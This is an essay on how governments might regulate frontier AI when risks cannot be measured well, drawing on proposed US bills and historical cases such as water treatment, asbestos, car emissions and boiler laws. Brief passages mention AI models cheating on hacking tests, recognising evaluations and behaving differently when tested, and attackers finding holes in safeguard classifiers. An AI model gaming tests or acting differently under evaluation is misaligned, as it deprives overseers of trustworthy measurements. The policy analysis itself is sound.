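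A record without disasters can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes prove little, because even if the flights had been independent, they would have been compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

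Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which emphasised scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is only partly fair, because those industries disputed existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophes does not exist yet. Some AI companies also warn of the danger themselves.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument in the same paper by distinguishing "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, because the process can produce that understanding.

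"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policies that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, monitoring after release and incident reporting. In February 2025, it counted only one as fully in place in the United States, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several others.

One argument for making documentation compulsory is that the risk of litigation discourages companies from doing it voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an injured person's lawyer can obtain the documents and use them in court. A company that investigates a risk thoroughly may therefore be worse off than one that never looked. A legal duty to document removes the option of leaving dangers unrecorded, and once the document exists, the company has a reason to deal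 with the danger it describes.

### What the evidence-first side can answer

Bommasani's group could accept most of this, since it resists only highly committal policy. The remaining dispute is whether process duties are as light as they look. One of the 15 policies would let courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of its competitors. A developer whose tests differed from everyone else's would then risk losing a lawsuit, so its safest course would be to copy its competitors' tests, whether or not they measured anything. The duty to write reports would in effect become a rule of conduct, without the evidence that such a rule is supposed to need.

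Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be small, because the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. They add that if disclosure leads to stricter regulation later, it will be because the evidence was persuasive. This addresses the worry about legislators but not the one about courts, which could start comparing documents before anyone had established which practices work.

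Required reports can also add bad evidence. If a law had made developers report their scores on hacking tests, regulators would have received inflated numbers, since Kouremetis found that more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The cheating was visible in the transcripts, so the argument for acting early is stronger for requiring developers to keep records and give outsiders access than for requiring them to report a particular score.

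Companies provide some evidence without being legally required to. AISI could study GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI gave it access, and Anthropic published its own review of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems. But a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever the results start to hurt its business, and the companies that volunteer may not be the ones that most need monitoring.

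### A break-even calculation

Whether to wait also depends on costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a duty costs 10 a year and halves the yearly chance, p, of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. The duty then prevents an expected loss of ½ × p × 1,000, or 500p, each year. It pays for itself if 500p is more than 10, which means that p must exceed 2%. In general, the break-even chance is

C / (r × L),

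where C is the yearly cost of the duty, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the loss.

The share of the risk that the duty removes, r, is as hard to measure as the risk itself. If r is a tenth instead of half, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 10%. This is the most serious problem for a duty built on an unreliable test, because the test may find the danger and still do little to reduce it.

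If the catastrophe would cost a million instead of 1,000, however, the break-even chance falls to 0.002%, and almost any duty seems worthwhile. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn against this reasoning in *An FDA for AI?*. They argue that imagining the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive response, and that a regulator should also consider how people would react as the danger developed.

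Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), reject such estimates. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI that matches human abilities, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They are right that a figure such as 2% would be a guess. But a legislature that rejects the duty because of its cost is also guessing that the probability is below the break-even point.

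Uncertainty is not by itself a reason to wait. Suppose legislators think it 80% likely that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, and 20% likely that it is 10%.

| | Chance is 0.5% (80% likely) | Chance is 10% (20% likely) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented per year | 2.5 | 50 | 12 |
| Cost per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Net benefit per year | −7.5 | +40 | +2 |

The duty will probably be a waste of money, but it is still worth having on average because it does so much good in the less likely case that it is useful.

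The cost of undoing a bad rule can reverse this answer. Suppose that researchers will discover within a year which of the two figures is right, and that repealing an unnecessary duty costs 5 in lobbying, litigation and abandoned compliance systems. If the legislature acts now, it gains an average of 2 in the first year but has an 80% chance of paying 5 for the repeal, an expected cost of 4, so waiting is better. If repeal cost less than 2.5, acting now would be better.

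That calculation assumes that the discovery will come whether or not the duty exists. If Casper and colleagues are right, the discovery comes only because the duty makes developers test and report, so a legislature that waits knows no more a year later. Acting now then brings 2 in the first year, less 4 for the possible repeal, plus an average of 8 in the second year from the 20% chance of keeping a duty worth 40. The total over two years is 6, compared with nothing from waiting. The same duty can be premature or overdue depending on where the knowledge comes from. The case for acting early is stronger the easier the duty is to repeal and the more evidence it generates.

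### When the developer must prove safety

Once a duty exists, an inconclusive test has to count against someone. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks. In tests, the model has failed to give useful help with a biological weapon, but some experts think the testers gave up too early, and nobody can settle the question before the release date.

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a firm must test its product and then wait for a regulator to decide from the results whether it can take a further step, such as selling the product. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way. Because the regulator can refuse, companies have a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to use methods the regulator trusts. That incentive weakens after approval. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that, for drugs the FDA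 approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up study commitments after five years.

The system works for medicines for several reasons. A drug is an identifiable molecule. Researchers know most of the ways it can cause harm, such as liver damage, and have established methods for estimating how often each occurs. Regulators can see that a trial is taking place, and a drug that fails usually goes unused afterward and does no harm.

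Frontier models meet these conditions poorly. A user can change a model's behaviour by training it further, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. Testers look for harms that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that regulators tested American financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but not against a severe enough fall in house prices. A veto over release alone may also come too late, because somebody could steal an unreleased model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI, which better tests and a more closely observed industry could make workable.

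Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before their release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress also let the regulator veto their release today, the regulator would have no agreed standard for passing. It could refuse nearly everything, or approve models on evidence it knew to be weak.

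### When the developer must justify its assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. Development would stop if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger or if the experts found the defence inadequate.

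For an existing model, Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions: that the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that their practice tasks are valid stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that their elicitation was adequate. In the biological weapon example, the developer would have to explain why the failed attempts show that the model lacks the ability, rather than that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

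Predicting the dangers of future models requires seven more assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for a "precursor", an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap is wide enough for a test to fall within it. Suppose a laboratory tests its model each time it has quadrupled the computing power used in training, but the dangerous ability appears when computing power has only doubled since the precursor. Both abilities can then first show up in the same test, so the precursor gives no advance warning.

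Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is human misuse, because experts can study what criminals can do. They see no clear way to do this for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that no human has considered. The proposal is therefore much stricter than the process duty it resembles, since a developer cannot comply by writing down that an assumption is unjustified. If reviewers applied the test as written, which requires assumptions to hold "with very high probability", they would probably have to stop frontier development now.

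The proposal's requirement to publish a list of assumptions is useful even without its duty to stop. Regulators could use the list to see which parts of a safety claim rest on evidence, and researchers could use it to find specific gaps to work on. The duty to stop is harder to administer, because the reviewers have no better measurements than the developer and would have to decide how much doubt is too much.

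### When the government must prove danger

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders place most of the burden on the state. In the six-week example, the developer could release its model unless the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk" and could support the finding at a hearing. The definition of that phrase, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is less demanding than the phrase sounds. A risk can be present even if the catastrophe is years away, so a Secretary could arguably act well before an attack was about to happen.

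For a short time, though, the developer bears the uncertainty. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding and without a technical assessment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Until a final order replaces the provisional one, courts can review it only on constitutional claims, and the penalty for disobeying it is up to $10 million a day.

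The government must then work quickly. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. That order needs a written finding with its factual basis, and a court can set it aside as arbitrary. Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on this ground.

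A technical assessment is compulsory only if the Secretary has published methods for one, so the emergency power can be used before the science of measurement is mature. But this condition also gives the Secretary a reason to publish nothing, because every published method adds a step to an urgent procedure and gives the developer's lawyers something to compare the order with. However, an order made without a recognised method may be easier to attack as arbitrary. The bill requires a report to Congress twice a year on any changes to the methods, but it sets no deadline for publishing the first method.

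The burden of proof also affects who pays for better tests. Under approval regulation, a developer benefits from a convincing test because it needs one to sell its product. When the government must prove danger, a better test can only hurt the developer, so the state has to fund the research or get the evidence another way. The FRONTIER Act would rely partly on licensed assessors for this evidence, requiring them to notify the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

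### What early access would add

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 falls between these arrangements. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release.

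Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. Cruz thought it gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

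Access alone does not let the board stop a release. The burden of proof would depend on the standards the board wrote. If they required developers to show that a model could not help with a biological weapon, the bill would come close to approval regulation. Until the board had written any standards, the developer in the example could release its model after 45 days, even if the board's testers still had doubts.

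An earlier Warner bill, S.5061, would have required only access to models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would have given the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before release, without requiring government approval or requiring the developer to fix anything. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 had already set up a voluntary scheme under which companies may provide models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

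Early access has some value even without an agreed test. Government testers can find a dangerous ability that the company missed, and such a finding is convincing. Unlike any single company, they can also run the same exercises on every developer's models and learn which exercises predict later problems. If a model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, the software's owners have a few weeks to repair them. But 45 days of access is not enough to certify that a model is safe, and a developer that advertised its model as "government-tested" would mislead its customers.

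Access also gives officials discretion when nobody has agreed on what they are looking for. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A board that published its methods and the reasons for its conclusions would be easier to hold to account, even while its methods were poor.

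Another of Warner's drafts shows how hard it is to regulate models by the danger they pose instead of by computing power, as Newsom asked in 2024. The July text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and includes models that somebody "could" modify to perform that well. A developer would then need a reliable capability evaluation just to find out whether the law applied to it, and a model that did badly on the test might still be covered because somebody could modify it to do better.

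## How did earlier laws treat hazards nobody could measure?

Congress has tried to control hazards from drinking water, asbestos, cars and food that officials could not measure well, and the resulting statutes and court judgments are useful to anyone drafting AI law. Those hazards were easier to deal with in two respects. A parasite behaves the same way whether or not the water is being tested, while an AI model may detect a test and behave differently. Doctors had also seen the infections and cancers, so officials knew what they were trying to prevent and could later check whether it had become rarer.

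### Drinking water

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set a maximum level for a contaminant if it is "economically and technologically feasible" to ascertain the contaminant's level in public water systems (U.S. Code, 2017). If that is not feasible, the EPA must instead specify each known treatment technique that reduces the contaminant enough to satisfy the Act. This treatment requirement is a substitute duty, which is a process duty that a statute allows in place of an outcome duty when nobody can measure the outcome.

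In 1989 the EPA used this power against Giardia, an intestinal parasite, by requiring water systems that draw on rivers and lakes to remove or kill 99.9% of it. If a river contains one parasite in every 100 litres, the treated water contains one in every 100,000 litres, and no water company can routinely search that much tap water. But an engineer can put a million parasites into a test filter, count the 1,000 that come through, and conclude that the filter removes 99.9%. The company then demonstrates compliance by measuring things that are easy to check, such as the cloudiness of the filtered water and the dose of chlorine.

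The substitute duty still depends on a measurement, but one that can be made in a test plant instead of at the tap. Under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, the EPA must examine how well a technology works in the field, "not solely under laboratory conditions", before treating it as available. When the agency proposes a treatment technique, it must publish an analysis of the likely health benefits and costs, including those of the alternatives.

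An AI law could similarly require a particular safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks questions about building weapons, without anyone having to estimate the probability of an attack. Testers could run the classifier against thousands of known attacks, much as the engineer tests the filter. Unlike parasites, however, attackers can study a safeguard and look for holes in it, so a classifier that stops 99.9% of this year's attacks may stop far fewer next year.

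Combining safeguards is also less reliable for AI than in water treatment. If a filter lets through 1% of parasites and chlorine fails to kill 10% of those, 0.1% survive both. Two AI safeguards with the same individual failure rates would match that only if attacks that got past the first were no more likely than others to get past the second. If every prompt that gets past the first also gets past the second, the combined failure rate is still 1%. A regulator would therefore have to test the safeguards together, and keep testing them.

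An agency may also want to use a substitute duty for a hazard it can measure. Lead is easy to measure in water, but the EPA chose a treatment technique for it anyway, partly because much of the lead comes from customers' own pipes. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed this. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (1994), the court found that Congress had not clearly required the EPA to set a maximum level whenever measurement was affordable. The decision was sensible for lead, since a water company can't control every customer's plumbing. But a drafter who wants measurements to replace procedures once measurement becomes possible should say so in the statute.

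### Asbestos

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to set "emission standards" for hazardous air pollutants, and it provided no alternative for emissions that couldn't be measured. In 1971 the agency proposed to ban all visible asbestos emissions from demolition work. Industry objected that the ban would make it impossible to demolish any large building, since some dust always escapes, and nobody could measure how much of it was asbestos. In 1973 the EPA instead adopted a work practice, which required companies to wet crumbling asbestos insulation and remove it before wrecking a building's load-bearing parts.

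In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to throw out a charge that a company had ignored this rule in Detroit. The statute told the EPA to set each emission standard "at the level" that provided an ample margin of safety, and the majority concluded that Congress had meant a numerical limit. Because the statute was criminal, and a knowing violation could bring a fine of $25,000 a day and a year in prison, the majority resolved doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour.

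Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that, because nobody could measure asbestos emissions, Congress could hardly have ordered the EPA to regulate them while allowing it to use only numerical limits. Under the majority's reading, the agency had to either stop demolition or leave the dust uncontrolled. Stevens had the better argument about what Congress wanted, but the majority had reason to be cautious about sending people to prison under a doubtful reading of the statute.

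By the time of the judgment, a 1977 amendment to the Act already let the EPA prescribe a "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standard" when an emission limit was not feasible. Stevens noticed that the enforcement provisions still mentioned only emission standards. On the majority's reading, the EPA could therefore write a wetting rule but not enforce it. Congress fixed that in November 1978. In 1984 the EPA was still reinstating parts of the asbestos rule that prescribed equipment or work practices.

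An AI law that authorised only a ban on releasing models above a certain level of risk would be open to the same argument. If the regulator could not measure the risk and ordered developers to follow a testing procedure instead, a developer could say that the procedure was not a risk limit. Stevens's other argument, that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own statute, would help less now, because the Supreme Court told federal judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to decide such questions for themselves. A drafter should therefore expressly authorise testing procedures as a substitute for the risk limit, and mention them again in the sections on penalties and court review.

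Section 112(h) of the current Clean Air Act is a better model than the 1970 text. It lets the EPA require a work practice instead of a numerical limit when measuring emissions from a class of sources is not practicable for technological or economic reasons. A company can use a different method if it shows that the method reduces emissions at least as much. Once a numerical limit becomes feasible, the EPA has to set one. An AI statute could copy all three provisions, but a developer would struggle to show that its own method worked as well as the required one when nobody could measure the effect of either.

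Courts enforce the first condition. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit struck down work practices for some ceramics kilns because the EPA had not met the Act's requirements for using them. The agency had found only that it lacked data on the kilns' emissions, not that nobody could measure them. AI regulators likewise have little data on how often models misbehave in ordinary use, but developers could collect much of it from their own logs. A substitute duty is easier to defend for the risk of a biological attack, because no amount of record-keeping would reveal its probability.

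Water also visibly reduces asbestos dust at demolition sites. The EPA could require wetting with some confidence because it knew the dust would decrease and had to estimate only by how much. Few AI safety procedures have such an obvious effect. If a law requires a developer to write a plan and have an auditor check it, the plan may reduce the risk a great deal or hardly at all.

### Car emissions

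Congress could measure car exhaust but did not have the technology to control it. Earlier law had limited emissions only as far as existing technology allowed, and progress was slow. In 1967 the responsible cabinet secretary told Congress that the technology had meandered until regulation "took it by the hand and gave it a good pull". Two years later, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

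The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by at least 90% from the 1970 limits, starting with 1975 models. This is technology-forcing law, which sets a target that companies cannot yet meet and gives them a deadline to invent a way. The EPA could grant a one-year delay if it found that the delay was essential to the public interest or welfare, that carmakers had made every good-faith effort, and that they had shown effective technology was not available. The delay was also allowed only if the National Academy of Sciences, which was studying the technology for Congress, had not found otherwise.

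Carmakers applied for the delay in 1972, and the EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), he had evidence from about 500 of the companies' test vehicles, only one of which had met the limits. None had gone 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. The EPA therefore predicted each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor".

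The choice of factor could determine whether a car passed. For hydrocarbons, the EPA used an average of 0.80 for Ford, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy had used 2.5. Suppose a car emits 0.40 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, just below the limit of 0.41. Its predicted emissions at 50,000 miles are 0.32 grams per mile using the EPA's factor, which is a pass, but 1.0 gram using the Academy's, more than twice the limit. The EPA had even less evidence for General Motors, so it took emissions from a car without a catalytic converter and calculated what they would be if a converter worked as well as it had in other companies' cars, mainly Ford's.

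The court told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to delay the emission limits by a year. Carmakers had to show that they lacked the technology, and their failed tests were sufficient evidence unless the EPA could defend its more optimistic prediction. The agency had not explained its assumptions or estimated its margin of error. The judges also weighed the harm that a mistake in either direction could do. They expected a needless year's delay to do little environmental harm, because the limits for 1974 models already cut emissions substantially. Wrongly refusing the delay could disrupt an industry on which about one American job in seven depended.

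An EPA official had argued at the hearings that the agency could relax a limit that proved impossible, but probably could not restore one it had relaxed too soon. The court replied that a late relaxation would punish the most successful company. Ford seemed to be ahead, and if it retooled for the strict limit while a competitor did not, relaxing the limit at the last minute would leave Ford selling cars that cost more and drove worse. Similarly, an AI company that delays a model to install costly safeguards loses customers if the government drops the requirement the week before it applies.

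Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should assess engine tests. He would have required the EPA to let outsiders challenge its methods before it decided. That seems the better approach for AI, because few judges could choose between rival estimates of how a model will behave. A regulator that predicts a model's behaviour in use from a few hundred test runs is also extrapolating, and its critics should be able to question the method before the decision takes effect.

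The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces Ruckelshaus's second decision. He granted the year's delay but imposed interim limits, which were stricter in California. The California limits required catalytic converters on all passenger cars sent there, about 10% of national sales, so that companies could learn to mass-produce converters before having to fit them nationwide.

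| Limit for new cars (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 models, national | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 models, national interim limit | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 models, California interim limit | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| The 90% cut, originally due with 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Congress postponed the final limits to 1977 models, and the EPA postponed them again to 1978. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford proposed to freeze the existing limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). The White House (1975) said this would save fuel and avoid newly recognised health risks from the converters. In 1977 Congress set the full hydrocarbon limit to apply from 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981, with exceptions for some cars.

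Carmakers got five or six extra years, but technology-forcing still worked. Most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, and the interim limits were already about 60% below the 1970 limits. By 1981 the carbon monoxide limit was 96% below the emissions of a car without controls. Cars on the road often emitted more than new cars did in official tests, so the real reductions were smaller. Even so, companies accused of conspiring to delay the technology seem unlikely to have introduced it as quickly on their own.

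Legislators could force carmakers to cut emissions because emissions could be measured. Carmakers knew what 3.4 grams per mile meant, the EPA had prescribed a test procedure, and anyone with the equipment could check the result. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such measure. A law that required a 90% cut in that risk would have no baseline, and developers could comply by changing how they estimated it. Legislators could still force progress on things testers can count. For example, they could require developers to reduce the success rate of a defined set of attacks by a given year, as long as somebody kept the set up to date.

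A one-year delay may also do much more harm with AI than it did with cars. The D.C. Circuit could treat another year of somewhat dirtier cars as a small addition to existing pollution, but if one dangerous AI model gets out during the extra year, its developer may be unable to recall it.

### The crash-test dummy

Around the same time, car safety regulators tried to make carmakers adopt a new technology while relying on an unreliable measuring instrument. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars, starting in August 1975, to protect everyone inside even if they didn't fasten a belt. In practice this meant airbags. Between 20% and 30% of people used lap belts, and no more than 5% used combined lap and shoulder belts. To test a car, engineers would crash it with dummies inside and measure the forces on their heads and chests.

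In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit held, over carmakers' objections, that the government could require technology that was not ready to install, because Congress had passed the safety law to make the industry develop new technology. But safety requirements under the law also had to be "stated in objective terms". The court took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instruments instead of opinions.

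The dummy failed this requirement. NHTSA had taken the dummy's specification from an engineering society whose subcommittee considered it only a guide. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. It was also too loose about the chest and the construction of the head. Two laboratories could test identical cars with dummies that met the specification and get opposite results.

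NHTSA promised not to penalise a company whose own tests were sound if the government got a worse result only because the dummies differed. The court called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the difference. It told the agency to specify the dummy properly and then give carmakers a reasonable time before the duty began. The majority said the agency could require a company to invent an airbag, but could not also require it to invent the instrument for testing it.

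Judge William Miller disagreed in part. He thought that "objective" meant only "measurable", that the law treated safety requirements separately from methods of testing compliance, and that the government could make the industry help develop the tests. He also warned that the decision would indefinitely postpone a promising safety device.

His warning was largely right, though the dummy was not the main reason. According to an NHTSA letter to Senator Warren Magnuson, the dummy became the agency's principal focus after the judgment. NHTSA published a detailed specification about eight months later, in August 1973. Yet in June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) still listed automatic protection as one of three options, and proposed to extend that arrangement by a year. Some form of automatic protection did not become mandatory in all new cars until September 1989, and political argument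 took up most of the time between the specification and that requirement.

An AI test could not meet the Sixth Circuit's definition literally, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. If a law allows a failure rate of up to 5% and a model's true rate is exactly 5%, two laboratories that each run it 200 times could easily get anything from 2% to 8%. With 10,000 runs each, they would usually get between 4.6% and 5.4%. A statute could therefore require the results to agree within a stated margin over a stated number of runs. It would also have to specify the scenarios, instructions and computing budget, just as a crash-test standard has to specify the dummy's neck.

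If a regulator publishes fixed test scenarios for AI, developers can train their models on them. NHTSA mostly avoided this problem because publishing the design of a crash-test dummy helps honest engineers and does not change the physics of a crash. An AI regulator could keep its scenarios secret and publish only how it generates and scores them, but developers would then be less sure they could reproduce the government's result.

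A repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the crash-test dummy was a good model of a human body. In the 1990s, airbags killed children and small adults, whom the main dummy, an average-sized man, did not represent. NHTSA later required tests with dummies of different sizes. Regulators discovered this gap by counting deaths, and that would be a poor way to discover that an AI evaluation had missed a catastrophic risk.

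Miller's dissent is stronger for AI than it was for cars. NHTSA could write a specification for a dummy, but a government with few AI specialists may need developers to build the evaluations. The majority objected to penalising a company under a test that nobody had properly defined. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to create and share tests, and penalising them only if they fail to do so.

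### The Delaney clause

Food law shows how an unchanged legal limit can apply to more substances as instruments improve. In 1958 Congress adopted the Delaney clause, which forbids the approval of any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It makes no exception for small doses. Detection hardly matters for a sweetener, because the manufacturer knows it is there, but the ban takes effect for traces of packaging, pesticides or animal drugs only when somebody can find them.

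Suppose a carcinogen gets into food from its packaging at five parts per billion. A laboratory that can detect nothing below one part per million finds none, so the food appears lawful. Twenty years later a better instrument detects the carcinogen, and the food is illegal even though its recipe and its danger have not changed. In the decades after 1958, chemists went from measuring parts per million to parts per billion, and in some cases parts per trillion.

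The ban's severity became hard to defend. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit considered a similar clause on colourings. The FDA wanted to allow a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. If all 240 million Americans had faced that risk, the chance of one extra cancer in the whole country would have been about one in 80. The court held that the statute made no exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

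Congress had made an earlier exception in 1962, when cattle farmers wanted to keep using diethylstilbestrol (DES), a growth hormone that caused cancer. The DES proviso allowed a carcinogenic drug in animal feed if it did not harm the animals and left no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. "No residue" meant none that inspectors could find with a government-approved method, so a more sensitive instrument in a university laboratory would not immediately make the meat illegal.

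But requiring an approved method can also make officials disregard evidence they already have. In the early 1970s, researchers using radioactive tracers found DES in cattle at levels that the approved method had missed. Under the proviso, those findings did not count because radioactive tracing was not an approved method. The FDA tried to withdraw the drug on other grounds, lost in court in 1974 because it had denied the manufacturers a hearing, and banned it in 1979.

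The FDA eventually settled on a 1987 regulation that reversed the order of the decision. The agency first chose an acceptable lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, then calculated the amount of residue that would cause it, and required the drug's manufacturer to supply a method sensitive enough to detect that amount. This works because toxicologists have models, however rough, that relate dose to cancer rate. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how well an AI model must do on a biology test before it adds one in a million to the yearly risk of an attack.

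The rest of the 1962 approach could work for AI. A law that banned any model "found" to have a dangerous capability, without naming a test, would become stricter as testers improved, and might eventually ban models that gave criminals only trivial help. It would also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly. A law that named an approved test would be more predictable, as long as an official could replace the test quickly and act on convincing evidence from other sources in the meantime.

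The power to replace an approved test matters more for AI than for chemical residues because AI tests can become less reliable over time. Chemists rarely lose the ability to detect a residue they could find the year before, but an AI evaluation can stop working when its questions leak into training data or when models learn to recognise it. The approved test would then keep producing reassuring results.

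## How did earlier standards bodies build the missing measurements?

A law can name an approved test only if somebody has developed one. Congress began regulating steamboat boilers in 1838, when inspectors had no useful way to test them. Doctors proposed limits on X-ray exposure in the 1920s, before they had agreed on a unit to measure it. Engineers and physicists later developed both measurements, though the work on boilers took decades.

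### Steamboat boilers

In 1824 a boiler explosion on the steamboat Aetna killed 13 people in New York harbor. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines, but they had almost no information about engines or boilers, and the proposal failed. After the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the House told the Treasury to find out why boilers exploded.

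The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and applied science, to investigate why steam boilers exploded. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team tested the popular explanations, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in a boiler could break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. They also found that the more water they injected into very hot steam, the further the pressure fell, which contradicted the theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler.

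This knowledge hardly reached the people who ran the boats. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that the Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after an explosion on the Moselle killed 151 people near Cincinnati. The law required an inspection every six months but gave no criteria for passing one, and even a careful look at a boiler revealed almost nothing about its strength. The inspector's only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid per inspection.

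Congress took another 14 years to pass a better law. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) explains that boat owners objected, experts disagreed about the causes of explosions, and many politicians doubted that the Constitution allowed such regulation. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study, this time in 10,000 copies.

The 1852 law finally gave inspectors a test. They filled the boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler that would run at 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler leaks or tears during this hydrostatic test instead of exploding. Inspectors only had to see whether the boiler held, so they did not need to know which theory of explosions was right. The law also created a government-funded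 federal inspection service that licensed engineers and pilots.

### Did the steamboat laws save lives?

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Their annual figures give these averages, leaving out 1838 itself, when about 280 people died:

| Period | Deaths per year | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
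|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before the first law | 50 | 2.6 | 22 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 111 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 72 | 0.2 | 3 |

The death rate fell by more than half after the 1838 law, which had no criteria, but travel had been getting safer since the 1820s as builders and crews learned from experience. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no significant effect of the law. Annual deaths still doubled because many more people were travelling, and that increase probably mattered more to the public than the falling rate.

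The 1852 law had a significant effect. Projections by Langlois and colleagues imply that about 130 explosions would have happened between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the 47 that did. The gap narrowed from 1853, when 22 explosions were expected and 5 happened, to 1860, when 10 were expected and 6 happened, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were already coming.

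Other changes made boilers safer around 1852. Boats had begun to use "doctor" pumps, which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, and wrought iron had replaced brittle cast iron in boiler ends. But if these changes explained the whole improvement, it should have started before the law did. Langlois and colleagues looked for a similar break in 1848 and 1850 and found none.

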